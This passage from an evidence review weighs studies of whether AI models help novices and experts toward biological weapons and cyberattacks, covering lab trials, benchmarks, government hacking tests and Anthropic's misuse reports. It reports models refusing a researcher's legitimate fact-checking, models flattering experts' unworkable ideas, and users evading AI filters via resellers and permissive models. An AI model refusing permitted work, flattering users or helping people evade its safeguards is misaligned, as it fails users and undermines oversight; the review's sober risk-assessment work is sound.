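The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about ten successes among the LLM users. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't establish a benefit or rule out a moderate one.

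Results on the individual tasks hint that LLMs helped somewhat. LLM users did better on four of the trial's five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other participants. They also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that LLM users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

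The researchers also pooled the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLM users would be 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. It also covers only single tasks, while an attacker has to complete a series of them.

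The participants' task was in some ways easier than an attacker's, because they did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they practiced the steps separately. It was also harder in some ways, because they could not study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue after eight weeks.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the study, told The Economist that nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices managed to make a virus (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, 2026). More than half of the novices who succeeded had used only the internet, so their success is a reason to worry about access to laboratories and materials as well as AI.

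### Larger gains on a computer

Another trial from February 2026 found a much bigger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight groups of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

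Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having LLMs and not. Another 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer tasks that involved programming, usually one each. Because only ten people answered the written questions, a couple who were unusually good or bad at using LLMs could change those results a lot. Everyone also knew whether they had an LLM, which may have affected how hard they tried.

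Novices with LLMs beat experts without them on three of the four benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A fourfold gain from a very low base can also still leave a low score. On one of these benchmarks, a test of practical virology, novices with LLMs scored 28%, according to The Economist. The LLMs often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were poor at drawing out or recognizing good answers.

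The ratio was about four in the computer trial and about 1.4 in the laboratory trial. Better AI does not explain the difference, because both trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The computer trial required only correct answers, while the laboratory trial also required people to carry them out. The laboratory figure is more relevant to Hendrycks's claim that risk grows in proportion to the number of skilled people, because that claim is about people who can make a pathogen.

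### Tacit knowledge and bad advice

Critics of the biological argument often point to tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by doing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programs, told The Economist that people who need a model's help will not know when that help is wrong. Joe Torres, another author of the Active Site study, said that the LLMs often gave quick, plausible but mistaken answers. Participants who used them more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

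In October 2026, SecureBio's scientists answered the wider argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). They accept that expert judgment is a real obstacle and say that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. But they think critics lump expert judgment together with much easier skills. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a whole procedure or spot common failures in weeks to months. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only these basic skills.

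As evidence, Jia and colleagues point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. Most of those students have teachers, so they are a poor guide to what someone can learn alone and in secret. The Active Site trial is a better guide, and it partly supports SecureBio. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Far fewer completed all three core tasks, though, and the low completion rate does not show whether they failed because of poor manual skill or poor information.

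A November 2026 reanalysis helps to separate the two. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by SecureBio's Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) working with RAND, examines the LLM users' conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so an LLM should have been especially useful.

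Of the 77 LLM users, 60 requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right materials, and four of those had chosen an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

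The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% calculated by assuming that all 56 had started with a workable choice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the LLMs had frequently given wrong advice, so the LLMs' errors explain part of the trial's null result. If all 60 people who requested materials had made a workable choice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Hands-on skill also remained a serious obstacle, since 17 people who made a workable choice still failed.

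The reanalysis supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, since novices did follow bad advice in the laboratory, but it also suggests that the problem may shrink as models improve. Recognizing bad advice matters less if models give less of it, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and cope better with badly worded questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, although only a repeat can show how many more people would finish. Brent and McKelvey went further in 2025, concluding from examples of model capabilities that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The Active Site trial, which began about a month later with models from that period, gives no evidence that they could do so reliably for novices.

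### Experts, newer models and what nobody has tested

There is less evidence on newer models. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, as pilots with ten or fewer people or as short experiments. Anthropic has also run written trials with novices. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found a notable gain in planning how to acquire a bioweapon and contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

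In more recent trials, Anthropic tested experts. The Economist reports that people with doctorates who used the company's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster, and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments, than those with only the internet. Every protocol still contained errors serious enough to make the experiment fail, though experts are better able than novices to notice such errors. Anthropic's evaluators also found that the models tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is particularly concerned about people with some expertise, but researchers still lack good data on whether AI helps this group more than it helps beginners.

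Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial the company ran before releasing the model's weights. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another model with public weights. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users 0.4, but a single Kimi user with 56 points accounted for most of the difference. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros fit that conclusion, but without an internet-only group the trial could not measure how much either model helps beyond what people can do with the internet alone.

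Active Site planned a follow-up to its laboratory trial for later in 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. Torres is especially interested in people who are skilled at getting the most out of AI, whom the first trial was not designed to study. No public experiment has tested whether AI helps people make a disease-causing virus or bacterium, or produce one in the quantities a weapon might need. Researchers may never be able to run that test in full, because making the components of a biological weapon to measure how much AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

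## Model tests, recorded misuse and expert forecasts

Trials with human participants take months, and developers have usually released newer models by the time the results appear. Companies and governments therefore also test models without human users, which is much faster.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, are about solving practical problems in virology experiments. Fifty-seven virologists helped develop the questions, often from difficulties in their own work, and tried to make the answers hard to find with a web search.

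The researchers gave virologists questions from their own specialties, excluding any the virologists had written or reviewed, and compared their scores with the models'. Hendrycks and Hiscott reported in AI Frontiers that OpenAI's GPT-4o outscored 53% of these experts, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 75th percentile and OpenAI's o3 the 95th. Claude's scores have risen since, and Anthropic says LLMs now sometimes beat specialists in their own subjects.

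A model could outscore most virologists on the test and still get most questions wrong. Reflection AI reports that experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images, the only ones it used from the full set of 279. The score is so low partly because a question can have several correct statements, and a person must pick out all of them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the VCT a reasonable proxy for "genuinely useful virological ability". They contrast it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark that mostly covers theory. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on that benchmark, compared with 60% for human experts. A critic could dismiss that result by arguing that theory was never the main obstacle. The VCT tests troubleshooting, which is closer to what experienced virologists know and textbooks leave out, and an attacker whose experiment has failed needs the same help as an honest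 researcher.

But the proxy doesn't measure whether a user can notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the remedy. In the Active Site trial, models of o3's generation gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks.

### From scores to risk

Turner (2026) makes the objection more general in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. He has spent about 15 years in and around biodefense, and his review of hundreds of papers focuses on the gap between what these tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

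*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines test results with historical cases and expert judgment to estimate the risk of real attacks. In its model, if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths for an average epidemic of this kind, which would be a catastrophe, though with fewer deaths than COVID-19 caused. The estimate is weakest in its assumption of an extra 10%, because nobody can derive that figure from a VCT score.

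In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence a few months before the VCT appeared. They concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk and that research on the subject was young and often speculative. Their review covered four studies of chatbots' use in planning and information gathering. None tested a model newer than Claude 3, and one had no internet-only comparison. They asked researchers to study the whole chain from intention to release and to pay more attention to specialized tools for designing proteins and genomes than to general chatbots.

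Their verdict on the models of 2024 still looks right, and the Active Site trial has since tested one of the later steps that they said everyone was neglecting. But they also cited an American commission's view that LLMs offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. That view is harder to defend now that models do well on questions written so that a web search won't answer them.

### Tests of hacking

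A model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish on a computer, so tests of hacking leave out less than tests of biology. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes attacks on a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. Its designers had not planted a way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. No model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

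The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a head start. After its April test, the institute had explained that the lack of defenders makes its networks easier targets than real ones, and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The December result is strong evidence that attackers' tools are improving quickly, but it offers little evidence about the offense-defense balance because nobody was defending the network, with or without AI.

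Evidence from real networks is more useful on that point. Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. At the time, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, helped by cheap open models and freely available hacking software.

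The agency added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. AI was making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and organizations that neglected basic security suffered most. For now this gives attackers an advantage, although much of the damage is theft, spying and extortion. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about attacks on power grids and water systems, which would be far more dangerous. A successful test on a simulated office network is only indirect evidence about such attacks.

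### What people have tried to do with Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six involved conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Freelancers in Russia wrote software for a swarm of attack drones and tested it in simulation and on real circuit boards. An onboard AI model could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval.

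The Russian case fits both meanings of weaponization because AI helped make a weapon that contained AI. A small team made it, although Hendrycks and colleagues had expected such technology mainly from armies. But the people in these cases already had expertise and hardware, and their weapons could not spread on their own as a disease can.

Anthropic also describes five biology cases:

- A platform that resold access to AI models served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity. The research was to take place at a military institute. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator was back within days, and later sent sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models.
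- A researcher spent several weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude write a complete grant application in about an hour. It concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and proposed removing a gene to weaken a virus.
- A researcher in a state-supported program built a catalog of venom molecules and a system for improving them, with new painkillers as one stated aim.
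- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national program and asked Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and does not link any of the five cases to an attack. All of the research could serve medicine as well as weapons. The users' attempts to hide are weak evidence of bad intent, because anyone in a blocked country has to disguise their location to use Claude, even for harmless work. The deliberately vague progress reports are harder to explain that way, but scientists on state programs may have ordinary reasons for secrecy. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity tied to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

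News coverage was more dramatic. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* opened with "several potential plots", though it later explained that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic wrote that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats".

These users were also very different from the extremists in Hendrycks's 2023 story. They were trained scientists, several had state support, and some probably had access to dangerous viruses. They better fit the concern about people who already have some expertise. A state program of this kind could be more capable than a cult, but governments have a strong reason not to deliberately release a disease that would spread back to their own population. Such a program could still release one by accident.

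### Why the companies tightened their safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI's main concern about biological weapons was that AI would help novices make them. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone with basic technical training to make one. OpenAI took the same precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that kind of help.

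Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than demonstrating it. If a model does badly on tests like the VCT, its developer can be fairly confident that it won't help an attacker much. Once the model beats most experts, the developer can no longer be confident of this, but still doesn't know whether a novice would succeed with the model's help. The companies' decisions therefore reflect the limits of their tests as well as the abilities of their models, and citing those decisions as further proof of danger would count the same test results twice.

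By 2026, Anthropic was also concerned about experts misusing its models. It says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't say the same of its current models. It therefore restricts a much wider range of biology questions on its most capable models. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended a similar approach, arguing that developers should not wait for proof.

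The precautions also hinder legitimate work. When Turner asked AI models to check the facts in his review of biosecurity research, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he eventually checked them himself.

### The charge of hype

Anthropic sells the models whose dangers it describes, and some people suspect that the warnings are a form of advertising. The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that news organizations repeat it uncritically. A company might well benefit if people believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Anthropic also concludes that the safest way to offer advanced biology capabilities is through programs for vetted users, which an established company can run more easily than a small rival.

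The complaint about verification is fair, because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and techniques in its biology cases, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong, and outsiders therefore cannot check its interpretation. But a commercial motive does not make a claim false, and AI companies also have commercial reasons to play down the risks. Blocking biology questions turns away paying customers. The reassuring review by Peppin and colleagues had co-authors from Cohere and Mistral, which also develop AI models and would have to comply with any new rules.

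It makes sense to give more weight to evidence from people who don't sell AI models. The British government's tests support the companies' warnings about their models' hacking abilities, but the Active Site trial gives much less support to the idea that models already turn novices into virologists.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have estimated these risks, but they define disaster in very different ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the VCT. At a constant rate, that would mean one such epidemic about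 every 67 years instead of every 330. This fivefold increase is serious but well short of the "orders of magnitude" that Hendrycks and Hiscott expected.

Most participants thought AI would not meet this condition until after 2030, but SecureBio found that o3 had met it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5% a year. However, they may have pictured a much more capable AI passing the test in the 2030s, and they could reasonably respond to o3's result by trusting the test less rather than raising their estimate of the danger.

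The answers also seem inconsistent. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which is lower than the figure for a good test score, even though making the virus is much closer to an actual attack. The figures are therefore best treated as rough estimates. In the influenza scenario, the experts thought the risk would fall to 0.4% if companies made their models' safeguards hard to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Those measures combine the restrictions on models that Hendrycks favors with the screening that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

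A larger survey produced more alarming estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. Their examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. According to MIT News, the experts gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance, apparently without those efforts, and described the result as harm "that could kill millions".

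That description leaves out the financial half of the definition. The category includes cyberattacks, and an attack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. For comparison, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks, including false information and inequality, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be more than 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but the calculation suggests many experts were expressing strong concern rather than estimating each probability carefully.

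Neither survey's threshold is existential, since COVID-19 killed far more than a million people and humanity recovered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, used a much higher threshold, a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, and the chance by 2100 at 2% and 10%. These estimates cover every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, including loss of control, so the share due to weapons must be smaller. Forecasters also considered a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponization ranked below them.

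Forecasts of extinction are rarer. In a 2022 tournament summarized in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median specialist in biological risk gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of causing extinction. The median generalist forecaster gave 0.8% and 0.01%. These forecasts cover all engineered pathogens, whether or not AI helped to make them. The two groups differ by a factor of about four on catastrophe and 100 on extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median is a crude method, but it suggests the specialists thought about one such catastrophe in three would end in extinction, and the generalists about one in 80.
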